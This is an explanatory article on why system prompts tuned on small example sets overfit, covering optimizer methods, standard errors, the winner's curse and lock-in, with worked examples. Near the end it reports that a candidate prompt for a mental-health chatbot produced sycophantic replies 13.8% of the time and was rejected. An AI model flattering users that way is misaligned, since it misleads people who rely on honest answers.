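# Why prompts tuned on a small benchmark slice fail in other deployments, and how to test for it

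## How prompts are tuned and scored

Prompt tuning means improving a language model's written instructions by trying different versions and keeping the one that scores best on a set of examples. Companies that build products on language models use it because it changes a model's behavior without retraining, which is expensive and may be impossible if the provider sells only access to the model. The set of examples is usually small, often a few dozen. Once the product is live, the prompt is used with people, requests and software that the examples never covered. There it may do worse than a version that lost the comparison, or even worse than the original instructions. Whether it does depends a good deal on where the competing versions came from, which examples were used to compare them, and how many examples there were.

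### Operators, system prompts and scenarios

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message. It can govern, among other things, the system's role, what it should avoid, its tone and the format of its answers, according to Microsoft's guide for designers, *System prompt engineering*. System instructions come before every message in the conversation, according to Anthropic's technical documentation, *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, so a single clumsy sentence in them can affect every reply the product gives.

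The operator is the company or developer that deploys the model to users, usually by writing that prompt. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines operators as "Companies and individuals that access Claude's capabilities through our API" (an API is an interface through which one program calls another). Users are the people who talk to the model, and one developer can be both operator and user. Anthropic notes that operators often do not follow these conversations as they happen, so the prompt has to cope with cases that nobody at the company is watching. In one of the document's examples, an operator demands formal English and a user writes in French. The prompt does not make clear whether the operator cared about formality or about English.

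A scenario is one kind of situation that an operator's model must handle, with its own users, inputs, policies and tools. Most products face several. Suppose an online shop has a support assistant that runs on a language model. Customers write about late parcels, damaged goods, lost passwords and refunds, each of which is a scenario. Refunds have gone badly, so a developer at the shop collects 50 old refund tickets, each with the customer's message, the order record and the decision that an experienced employee considers right. The assistant passes a ticket if it reaches the same decision. The developer tests 40 versions of the system prompt on these tickets and uses the highest-scoring one for the whole assistant.

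The 50 tickets are the shop's benchmark slice, the limited set of scored examples it uses to compare prompts during tuning. Each of the 40 versions is a candidate prompt. The prompt the assistant used before tuning is the untouched prompt, and it belongs in the comparison as the baseline. Without it, the shop can't tell from a winning score of 80% whether tuning helped.

### The tuning loop

In each round of tuning, a person or program proposes candidate prompts, the model answers the examples under each candidate, and a metric scores the answers. The tuner discards all but the best candidates and bases new proposals on them, repeating the process until the budget runs out or the scores stop rising. For the shop, one full round with 40 candidates and 50 tickets means generating and grading 2,000 replies. A program that runs these rounds by itself is called a prompt optimizer.

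The usual mathematical statement of the goal is more ambitious than what the loop computes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, define the best prompt as the one with the highest expected score over a distribution P, meaning the whole population of inputs that the task can produce, each weighted by how often it occurs. No optimizer can calculate that expectation. What it has is n examples, and for a candidate c it takes the average:

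slice score of c = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Here rᵢ is the score on example i, which for the shop is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The loop finds the candidate with the highest slice score, and the shop hopes that this candidate also has the highest expected score.

### Where candidates come from

Optimizers differ mostly in how they write new prompts. An early and simple one is Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), which Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues introduced in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022). APE gives a language model a few pairs of inputs and correct outputs and has it infer the instruction that would turn one into the other. It samples many candidate instructions, scores them all on a small random subset of the training examples, drops the weak ones, tests the rest on fresh examples, and scores the last few on the full training set. With five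 example pairs per task, the chosen instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 short language tasks. Zhou and colleagues also tried having the model repeatedly write variants of the high scorers. This improved the pool as a whole but barely raised the top score, so they left it out of the default method.

While APE generates prompts from correct answers, ProTeGi, introduced by Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, revises them using mistakes. It runs the current prompt on a batch of examples, collects the errors, and shows them in groups of four to a language model, which writes several criticisms of the prompt that might explain them. Another call edits the prompt to address each criticism, and a third paraphrases the results for variety. ProTeGi carries the four best prompts into the next round, and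 to save money it spends more of its scoring budget on candidates that look promising. Over six rounds on four classification tasks, including detecting hate speech and attempts to break a chatbot's rules, it improved on the starting prompt by 15.3% on average. On the three tasks where Pryzant and colleagues tested whether iteration helped, the full search beat a version without it by a modest one to five points.

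*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extends written criticism to systems with several parts. A model criticises the final output, then uses that criticism to criticise the step before it, and so on back to the prompt. The name refers to the gradients of calculus, which neural-network training passes backwards through a network in a similar order. In the prompt experiments, a stronger model, GPT-4o, criticised the work of a weaker one, GPT-3.5, on three examples a round for twelve rounds. After each round, the researchers scored the edited prompt on separate validation examples and kept the edit only if the score had gone up. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9% on an object-counting task and from 72.9% to 81.1% on grade-school mathematics. The winning mathematics prompt had new directions to restate the problem, work in smaller steps and recheck the calculations.

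The analogy suggests that the criticism contains the information needed to improve the prompt, as a real gradient would. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested this by deliberately giving the optimizer wrong answers, which should have made the results collapse if the gradient were real. On three sets of hard questions, they found no significant drop in accuracy from training on the wrong answers. They think most of the gain comes from general advice about format and working style, which a model can give with or without the right answer. However, they ran the versions that check each edit on validation examples only five times each, too few to reliably detect even a fairly large effect. Still, a criticism can sound perceptive and lead to a helpful edit without being the reason the edit helps, so an operator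 needs the score even when the optimizer's reasoning is persuasive.

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), the newest of the four, is designed for systems that make several model calls and use outside tools, where it is hard to tell what went wrong from a pass or fail alone. A model reads the transcript of a run, including the reasoning, the tool calls and any error messages, and rewrites the instructions for one part of the system. If the new version beats the version it came from on a small batch, GEPA adds it to a pool and scores it on a larger validation set.

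GEPA differs from other methods in how it chooses which prompt to refine next. A search that always refines the highest-scoring prompt tends to stall because it keeps revising one idea. GEPA instead keeps candidates that achieve the best score on at least one validation example, discards those that another candidate dominates, and picks among the rest at random, favouring prompts that lead on more examples. With a small open model on four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, against 6.1 for always refining the highest-scoring prompt and 5.1 for a ProTeGi-style search. GEPA still returns only one prompt, the one with the highest average score on the validation set. Prompts can grow a lot during the search, and one grew from a single line asking for a search query to about a page of observations, strategy and detailed advice. The same loop can also tune an agent's whole harness,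 which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model.

A developer at the shop can run the same loop without special software by reading the failed tickets, rewording a sentence, rerunning the same 50 tickets and keeping the change if more of them pass. DSPy's *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA*, a tutorial for a widely used programming library, presents automatic optimization as a replacement for this "hand-tuning loop". Automatic optimization is faster and usually leaves a record of how many candidate prompts it tried. DSPy's version of GEPA tries around six on its lightest setting, and a person can easily try more than that in an afternoon without counting.

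### Training, validation and test examples

The tuning loop uses examples for different purposes, and it matters a great deal whether the same examples serve all of them. Training examples are used to write prompts. APE guesses an instruction from input-output pairs, and ProTeGi turns a prompt's failures into criticism. Validation examples are used to choose which candidates to keep. Held-out test examples come from the same source but are not used to write or choose the prompt. They are used to estimate how good the finished prompt is.

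Agrawal and colleagues separate the training and validation sets by limiting what their optimizers can see. The optimizers may read everything in the training set, including questions and answers, but may see only scores from the validation set. This stops them from copying validation answers into a prompt, but the validation set still shapes the result because its scores determine which prompts are refined and which one is selected. GEPA uses most of its budget for runs over the validation examples. APE separates its data less strictly, because the examples used to generate its instructions can come from the same training set later used to rank those instructions.

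The benchmark slice is whatever set the developer uses to rank candidate prompts, whether it is labeled training, validation or simply "our test cases". In the shop example, the developer uses the same 50 tickets to get ideas, rank the prompts and report the winner's result. To get a held-out test set, the shop would have to set aside other refund tickets before tuning began and not use them until it had settled on a prompt. If the developer looks at those results and goes back to editing, the reserved tickets have become part of the tuning, and the shop needs new ones. Even an unused set of refund tickets from the same inbox can show only whether the winner handles refunds, not whether it handles lost-password requests.

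### How precise a slice score is

A slice score depends on which examples happen to be in the slice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urges researchers to treat model evaluations as experiments and report their precision. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for doing this, describes the score as "a noisy estimate of an underlying population quantity". The standard error is the basic measure of this noise. It is the typical distance between the score on a random sample and the score on the whole population.

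For pass-or-fail grading the calculation is short. Suppose a prompt handles a proportion p of all refund tickets correctly. A single ticket then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging n independent tickets divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The true p is unknown, so in practice evaluators use the observed score instead. For 80% accuracy on 50 tickets, the formula gives √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. A prompt with a true accuracy of 80% would pass between 35 and 45 of the 50 tickets in about 95% of such samples, so its score could plausibly be as low as 70% or as high as 90%.

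Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. The published experiments on these methods don't use many more examples than the shop does. The table applies the formula to their sample sizes, assuming 80% accuracy throughout.

| Experiment | Examples for choosing prompts | Standard error | Test examples | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pryzant and colleagues, all tasks | 50 | 5.7 points | 150 | 3.3 points |
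| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, object counting | 100 | 4.0 points | 100 | 4.0 points |
| Melcer and colleagues, science questions | 50 | 5.7 points | 198 | 2.8 points |
| Melcer and colleagues, logic puzzles | 50 | 5.7 points | 120 | 3.7 points |

These figures are only a rough guide for ProTeGi, because Pryzant and colleagues report F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rather than accuracy. They averaged over repeated runs, which reduces the effect of random variation between runs but not the effect of which questions happened to be selected, if every run uses the same ones.

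The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, and real tickets often are not. If ten of the shop's 50 tickets come from one faulty discount code, a prompt will tend to get all ten right or all ten wrong, so the slice holds less information than 50 independent tickets would. Running the same ticket several times and counting each run as a new example has a similar effect. *evalci*, citing Miller, reports that correcting for such repeated sampling can more than triple the standard error.

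The shop chose the highest-scoring of 40 prompts, which makes that prompt's score too high on average. The standard error of 5.7 points doesn't include this bias, because it applies to a prompt chosen before seeing any scores.

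## Three ways a "best" prompt can fall short of the best

A better prompt than the shop's winner may exist for three unrelated reasons. The search may have stopped before reaching it. The winner may have scored highest on those 50 tickets by luck. Or the winner may really be the best prompt for refunds, while another does better on the full range of messages customers send. The developer sees one prompt at the top of a list in every case. Searching harder, the natural response to a disappointing prompt, helps only if the search stopped too soon.

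### Local optima, lucky winners and mismatches

Three scores distinguish these cases. For a prompt c, let S(c) be its score on the 50-ticket slice, R(c) its expected score over all refund tickets, and L(c) its expected score over everything the live assistant handles. The developer knows only S(c).

A local optimum is a prompt that no small edit improves, even though some quite different prompt has a higher S. The definition depends on what counts as a small edit. *Revealing Domain-Spatiality Patterns for Configuration Tuning* (2026), a paper about software settings, formalises this in the usual way, with a fitness landscape made up of a set of possible solutions, a rule for which solutions are neighbours, and a function that scores each one. If the shop's developer changes one sentence at a time, a prompt's neighbours are all the prompts that differ from it by one sentence. A prompt can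 be a local optimum under that rule but not under one that lets a language model rewrite the whole text.

Suppose the shop's prompt lists twelve refund rules, and changing any one of them lowers the score. A prompt that has the assistant look up the delivery date first, then apply three short rules, would pass six more tickets. A developer who changes one sentence at a time and keeps only the edits that raise the score would never reach the better prompt, because the half-converted versions in between contradict themselves and score worse than the original.

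A lucky winner has the highest S, but another prompt has a higher R. With a standard error of nearly six points on each score, a mediocre prompt can easily pass two or three more of these tickets than a better one. On a large enough batch of new refund tickets, the better prompt would score higher.

With a mismatch, luck plays no part. The winner has the highest R, but another prompt has a higher L. Say prompt A truly handles 90% of refund tickets correctly and 60% of everything else, while prompt B handles 86% and 82%. If refunds make up 30% of the shop's traffic, the averages are:

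A: 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69.0

B: 0.3 × 86 + 0.7 × 82 = 83.2

Prompt A wins the comparison on refunds but would score 14 points lower than the other prompt in the shop's actual use. It is the better choice only if refunds make up more than about 85% of traffic. Testing on more refund tickets would not correct the mistake, because A is better at refunds and the extra tickets would only make the developer more certain of that.

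### What more search can and can't fix

A little algebra separates the three problems. Call the prompt that the search returned f, and let s, r and l be the prompts with the highest possible S, R and L. The shop's total shortfall in live use is then:

L(l) − L(f) = [L(l) − L(r)] + [L(r) − L(s)] + [L(s) − L(f)]

The brackets stand for mismatch, luck and incomplete search, in that order. A perfect search would find s, making the last bracket zero without changing the other two. The last bracket can also be negative, which means that the prompt from the incomplete search works better in live use than the slice optimum, and the shop would do worse by searching further.

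That can easily happen, since every additional candidate is another chance for an ordinary prompt to do well by luck on the same 50 tickets. A longer search can also fit the prompt more closely to peculiarities of those tickets. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a comparison of three prompt optimizers that share one loop. In each of ten rounds, the optimizer proposes three new prompts, and the loop adopts the best of them only if it beats the current one on the training examples. One optimizer rewrites the prompt at random in light of its errors, another combines and mutates good prompts, as in biological evolution, and the third, SAGE itself, has a team of AI agents analyse the errors by writing and running code.

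On AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks across simulated everyday apps, the evolutionary optimizer's training accuracy kept rising while its accuracy on 57 validation tasks fell sharply in the later rounds. In those rounds, it was finding prompts that had a higher S but did worse on other tasks of the same kind. Zhu and colleagues limited this problem by taking the prompt with the best validation score instead of the last one, and that prompt had the highest test accuracy of any method they tried, 79.8%. On FiNER, a task of labelling financial terms, SAGE reached the highest training accuracy of the three but scored 76.5% on the test set, against 77.5% for random rewriting. One point on 441 test examples is only about four answers, so the FiNER result is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the AppWorld result.

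More examples of the same kind do reduce the effect of luck. In an early experiment, reported in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) built 60 system messages by combining five openings (such as telling the model that it is an expert mathematician), three task descriptions and four closing remarks (such as "This will be fun!"). These counts include the option of leaving each part out. They ranked all 60 messages on the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math problems. When Llama2-13B, a small open model from 2023, reasoned step by step, the plain message "Answer the following math question." alone had the highest score on the three smaller sets.

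| Questions | "Answer the following math question." | No system message | Highest of the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 25 | 52% | 44% | 52% |
| 50 | 50% | 46% | 50% |
| 100 | 47% | 47% | 49% |

The three wins in a row are weaker evidence than three independent wins would be, because each set contains the smaller ones and the same few lucky questions counted every time. Subtracting the scores for 50 questions from those for 100 gives the results on the 50 new questions. The model answered 22 of them correctly with the winning prompt and 24 with no system message. A developer who stopped at 50 questions would have reported a four-point gain that was gone at 100.

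The results for another small model, Mistral-7B, are more encouraging. The message that scored best on 25 questions tied for first on 50 and was one point below the best on 100. None of the 59 messages ever did worse than no message, and on 100 questions they scored between 37% and 44%, against 35% without one. Tuning would therefore have helped, although which message won was partly chance. The best message on 100 questions had scored slightly below average on 25.

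Battle and Gollapudi also tested the best hand-built message for each model and set size on a second set of questions from the end of the same test set. It scored lower in all twelve cases, by 4 to 31 points. Luck can explain the smaller drops but not the largest, in which Llama2-70B fell from 70% to 39% on 100 questions. Even the worst of the 60 messages had scored 62% on the original questions, so the second set must have differed in some other way. Examples from the same source are therefore not always the same kind of input.

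### What the search landscape looks like

How often a search gets stuck at a poor local optimum depends on where good prompts lie among bad ones. In *Localized Zeroth-Order Prompt Optimization*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2024) generated 300 random prompts for each of several short language tasks. They plotted the prompts so that those with similar numerical representations inside a language model sat close together, and coloured each by its validation accuracy. Prompts with nearly perfect accuracy were rare on every task, while prompts above 50% were common. They concluded that an optimizer with a limited budget should look for a good local optimum rather than the global one, and the optimizer they built on this principle outperformed competing methods.

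The plots show only that decent prompts are common, because Hu and colleagues identified local optima by their high accuracy and did not check whether each one beat its neighbours. The number of good peaks also changed when they positioned the prompts using a different representation, as expected if "local" depends on the choice of neighbours. And 50% is a low bar on a task where at least one prompt gets almost everything right. Still, *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) describes searches in which a language model proposes algorithms instead of prompts, and those landscapes also usually had many local optima with similar scores.

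Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, removed the problem of local optima altogether by testing every possible prompt. To make this feasible, they replaced language with coin tosses. In one experiment, the predictor has learned from sequences produced by two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time, each equally common. The prompt is a short string of tosses, and the task is to predict sequences from the 70% coin. A prompt works by convincing the predictor that it is dealing with that coin. For an ideal predictor, the odds that it is dealing with the 20% coin instead are:

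odds = (0.2 / 0.7)^heads × (0.8 / 0.3)^tails

Each head in the prompt makes the wrong coin less likely, and each tail makes it more likely. The best prompt is therefore all heads, even though a string with about 70% heads looks more like the task. But replacing one of five heads with a tail changes the prediction by less than one percentage point. After five heads, the odds of the wrong coin are 0.002, and the predictor gives heads a 69.9% probability on the next toss. After four heads and a tail, the odds are 0.018 and the probability is 69.1%.

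Wenliang and colleagues call this a flat landscape, meaning that many prompts are almost as good as the best, so the random choice of examples determines which one scores highest. Exhaustive search often returned the wrong prompt, and in some settings it did so more often with more data. They also tested real language models. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write many prompts meant to produce positive or negative film reviews, then measured how well GPT-2 and Gemma-3 predicted real reviews after each prompt. With 250 reviews, the top-scoring prompt was very rarely the one that was truly the best in the pool. It took about 1,700 reviews to get a 50% chance of finding the best prompt, while prompt optimizers typically use around 200 examples.

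Flatness means that good prompts have similar scores, but it leaves open whether prompts with similar wording do. Zhu and colleagues measured this with a semivariogram, a tool from geostatistics. They converted every prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the distance d between each pair. For all pairs at about the same distance, they then took half the average squared difference in training accuracy:

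γ(d) = average of (aᵢ − aⱼ)² / 2

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two prompts' accuracies. If similar prompts perform alike, γ is small at short distances and rises as prompts diverge in meaning, then levels off. Zhu and colleagues fitted the curve γ(d) = c₀ + c₁(1 − e^(−d/a)), where c₀ accounts for measurement noise and c₁ sets the height of the rise. The range, a, sets how far apart two prompts must be before one's accuracy is of little use in predicting the other's. The curve implies a correlation of e^(−d/a) at distance d.

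| Task | Prompts | Range | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (writing financial formulas as code) | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

Formula and AppWorld are rugged, meaning that a modest change in a prompt's meaning is enough to make its old score a poor predictor of its new one. FiNER is smooth, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to rules for one family of financial terms also helping with others. A search that makes small edits should get stuck more often on rugged tasks. However, all of these prompts came from the optimizers' own lists of top scorers, so the measurements describe the area around prompts that were already good and give little information about the rest of the landscape. Ruggedness also did not predict which optimizer would win. SAGE came first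 on Formula and the evolutionary optimizer came first on AppWorld, although the two tasks are about equally rugged. Both margins were a point or less on a couple of hundred test examples, so the order could easily change in a repeat.

### Whether a good local optimum is good enough

One could object that if good prompts are plentiful and the best ones are nearly tied, it hardly matters that the shop missed the global optimum. Wenliang and colleagues accept that a near-optimal prompt is fine for performance. They worry that people will read too much into the wording of whichever prompt happened to win. For refund tickets, the objection seems right, because a shop whose prompt is one point short of the best has more useful work to do than another week of searching.

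But prompts that tie on refund tickets may perform differently on tickets about lost passwords. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied the same problem in trained models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, then determine which model it returns, and the models may behave very differently on other data.

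D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both pairs of values fit early case counts equally well, but the epidemics they describe later differ greatly. In the simulation, two models that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

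They found the same thing in working systems. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point had almost identical accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a classifier's rank on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its rank on the pixelated ones. In medical genetics, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that performed about equally well on British patients. The rank correlation between a predictor's performance on those patients and on patients from other backgrounds was only 0.135. In a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to, 100 language models all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they varied widely in how much they relied on stereotypes about which jobs women do.

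D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a system for diagnosing skin cancer had learned to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. A model has to use the ink to get the best possible score on those images, so every top model will fail in the same way when the marks are missing. When a procedure is underspecified, by contrast, some of the top models work well elsewhere and some don't.

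Prompts A and B could be either case. If A's four-point lead on refunds is real, choosing B gives up some accuracy on refunds to gain much more elsewhere. If the two are equally accurate on refunds, choosing B improves accuracy elsewhere without losing any on refunds. On 50 tickets, 90% against 86% is 45 right answers against 43, so the developer can't tell which case applies.

The coin predictor suggests that prompts can have the same problem as the trained models in these experiments, even though every candidate prompt runs on the same model. The prompt of five heads and the prompt of four heads and a tail are almost tied on sequences from the 70% coin. Now suppose that, in use, five tails come up in a row, which happens about a third of the time with the 20% coin and about once in 400 with the 70% coin. After those tosses, the formula still gives a 60% chance of heads on the next toss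 with the five-heads prompt, but only 35% with the prompt that includes a tail. The prompt that includes a tail does slightly worse on the slice, but it adapts much faster to a coin that the slice never included.

This calculation assumes an ideal predictor, so it gives no estimate of how often tied prompts diverge in a real product. But it shows that two prompts can tie on the slice for two reasons. They may lead to the same behaviour everywhere, in which case either one works, or they may differ only on inputs that the slice leaves out.

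## Why the winning prompt's score is too high

Even if all future refund tickets are of the same kind as the 50 the shop used for tuning, the winning prompt will tend to do worse on new tickets than its slice score suggests, because the top score is usually due partly to luck that won't carry over. Selection optimism is the amount by which a winner's score overstates its true quality because the developer picked it for that score. It is also called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win.

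### How large the overstatement is

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt a formula from animal breeding. A breeder who picks the heaviest animals wants to know how much of their extra weight the next generation will inherit. A developer who picks the highest-scoring prompt similarly wants to know how much of its lead will last. The derivation starts by splitting each slice score into three parts:

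slice score = true accuracy + shared error + individual error

If the 50 tickets happen to be easy, every candidate scores higher, but this shared error doesn't change their order. Some prompts also happen to suit these tickets better than others do, and this individual error can change which candidate wins.

Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and e the standard deviation of their individual errors. If the two are independent, their variances add up, so the spread of the measured scores is σ = √(s² + e²). The share of the variation in scores that is real is then:

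h² = s² / (s² + e²)

If both parts follow a bell curve, the highest of K scores lies κσ above the average candidate's, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 2.16 for 40 and 2.51 for 100. The best estimate of any candidate's real lead is h² times its measured lead, so for the winner:

real lead = h² × σ × κ

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

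The shared error doesn't change the expected overstatement, because a fresh set of tickets is as likely to be unusually hard as unusually easy.

For the shop, suppose the 40 candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points and their individual errors have one of 4 points. The 4 points are less than the standard error of 5.7 because the candidates share part of the error. An individual error of this size means that two candidates get different results on about 8 of the 50 tickets. The standard deviation of the measured scores is then √(4 + 16), or 4.47 points, and h² is 4/20, or 0.2. The winner scores 4.47 × 2.16 = 9.7 points above the average candidate, but its true accuracy is only 0.2 × 9.7 = 1.9 points higher. If the average candidate handles 80% of refund tickets correctly, the developer will see a score of about 90% for a prompt whose true accuracy is about 82%.

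The table shows how the two leads change with the number of candidates and tickets.

| Tickets | Candidates | Apparent lead | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 6.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 40 | 9.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 50 | 100 | 11.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 200 | 40 | 6.1 points | 3.1 points |
| 800 | 40 | 4.8 points | 3.9 points |

Going from 40 candidate prompts to 100 adds 1.5 points to the winner's apparent lead but only 0.3 to its real lead. Testing more candidates therefore finds a slightly better prompt but overstates its lead by more.

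The developer is still right to choose the top scorer, which is the best guess when all the scores are equally noisy, but shouldn't expect it to score 90% in use. The developer can't detect this overestimate from the winning score alone, because the winner would lead the average by 4 × 2.16 = 8.6 points even if all 40 candidates were equally good.

The same problem can arise when a developer tests one rewrite at a time and keeps it only if it beats the current prompt. Suppose a rewrite lowers true accuracy by 5 points and the comparison has a standard error of 5 points. The rewrite will still look better than the current prompt about 16% of the time. In those cases, by Hu and Tang's calculation, the comparison is too favourable by 7.6 points on average, so the developer records an average gain of 2.6 points for a harmful change.

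### What repeated selection does in practice

Hu and Tang tested the formula on small open Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model received its current instruction and four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions. The best version replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a fixed set of examples. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). In some runs, the researchers also scored every candidate on 600 held-out examples to estimate its true accuracy.

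Most rewrites made the instruction worse. The first rewrite often improved on the one-sentence starting instruction, but after that only 4% to 39% of candidates were better than the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task. To check the formula, Hu and Tang picked each round's winner on one part of the 600 examples and measured its lead again on the rest. When they used 16 examples to pick the winner, between 1% and 51% of its lead was real. The formula's predictions of this share were off by an average of 6 percentage points across nine model-task combinations and slices of 8 to 256 examples.

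That test was easy because the formula's inputs came from the same data. A harder test used estimates from earlier runs to predict how far the first adopted rewrite in new runs would fall short of its original score. With 16 examples, the predicted shortfall was 9.0 points and the actual average was 9.1. But predictions for individual tasks were off by several points in both directions, so the formula is better for judging the likely size of the problem than for correcting a particular score.

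Hu and Tang then ran a larger study, fixing its design and hypotheses in writing beforehand. They did eight 20-round runs for each combination of model, task and slice size. They took the mistakes shown to the model from a separate pool, so the rewrites could not contain rules fitted to the scored examples. In the table, the excess is the final instruction's slice score minus its held-out accuracy, and the real gain is its held-out accuracy minus the starting instruction's. Both are in points. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

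| Model and task | Excess, 16 examples | Excess, 256 examples | Real gain, 16 examples | Real gain, 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The excess was smaller with the larger slice in all four cases, although on Banking77 the difference fell just short of statistical significance. On TREC, the larger slice also led to much better instructions. On Banking77, tuning brought no real improvement with either slice, yet the score on the 16-example slice rose by 12.5 points, so a developer who saw only that score would have thought the loop was working.

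The excess can also include a difference that existed before tuning. In *Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem*, Taneja (2025) tuned a reasoning prompt on five examples and raised its score on them from 40% to 80%. On ten test examples, it rose from 20% to 50%. The final scores differ by 30 points, but the starting scores already differed by 20, apparently because the five tuning examples were easier. The tuning examples therefore overstated the gain by 10 points, which is equivalent to one test example. Comparing gains instead of final scores removes the effect of an easy slice, but requires scoring the original prompt on both sets.

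By that measure, selection optimism is large in widely used optimizers too. Hu and Tang ran GEPA on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, with 16 validation examples. On TREC, the validation scores showed a gain of 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the figures were 18.8 and 1.2. With 256 validation examples, reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. Agrawal and colleagues measured their published GEPA gains on separate test sets, so these results don't cast doubt on them. The formula underestimated the gap between GEPA's reported and real gains, sometimes by almost half, probably because GEPA had already used the same validation examples to decide which prompts to develop further.

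GEPA's real gains were about the same with 16 validation examples as with 256. Scoring each candidate on the smaller set took fewer evaluations, so GEPA could try many more candidates, and the extra search seems to have made up for the noisier choices. A prompt with a badly inflated score can therefore still be good. But with MIPROv2, an optimizer that writes a pool of instructions and then searches within it, the larger set roughly doubled the real gain on TREC, from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

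The overstatement matters most to an operator whose prompt is already decent, because little real improvement is left. When Hu and Tang started Qwen3.5-4B's own loop from an instruction that it had already tuned, reported gains in the runs with 16 examples averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy changed by only −1.5 and +0.2 points, respectively.

### Lock-in

The formula assumes fresh examples for every decision, but most tuning loops reuse the same ones. Suppose the shop's winner scores 90% but has a true accuracy of 82%. Any later candidate has to beat 90% on the same tickets. A rewrite with a true accuracy of 85% would be better, but it would pass only about one time in ten, assuming its luck on those tickets is unrelated to the winner's. Otherwise, the loop would keep the weaker prompt because of its lucky score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect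 lock-in.

Their runs are consistent with that description but don't prove it. With 16 examples, the current instruction's score was too high by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. In separate runs with 256 examples, the share of candidates that appeared to be improvements fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that really were improvements seems to have fallen only to 16%. But most of these late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero on 600 held-out examples. Larger improvements became rare about as quickly as the loop stopped finding any, so it may not have missed much.

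An inflated score to beat can even be useful. If most rewrites are harmful, it rejects more bad changes than good ones. In a small experiment, Hu and Tang compared three runs that drew 64 new examples every round, which should prevent lock-in, with three that did not. The runs with new examples adopted twice as many changes but had a smaller real gain, 14.4 points against 21.3.

### Eight rounds of selection on live users

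Selection optimism persists even when every round uses fresh data, as a live deployment of SAGE illustrates. Zhu and colleagues used SAGE to tune the system prompt of Ash, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot. In each of eight cycles, SAGE analysed recent conversations and proposed new prompts, which clinical experts reviewed. The company then ran an A/B test that randomly assigned users to the current prompt or one of up to three new ones. After about 48 hours, it adopted the prompt with the largest increase in next-day retention, the share of users who come back the following day.

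A prompt also had to pass checks for unsafe replies and sycophancy. In one cycle, the company rejected a prompt that asked for brevity because 13.8% of its replies were sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt, even though its effect on retention was acceptable.

Seven cycles produced a new prompt, and in the other the old one stayed. Multiplying the seven measured improvements together gives a cumulative gain of 29.4%:

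1.0591 × 1.0245 × 1.0152 × 1.0512 × 1.0177 × 1.0309 × 1.0653 = 1.294

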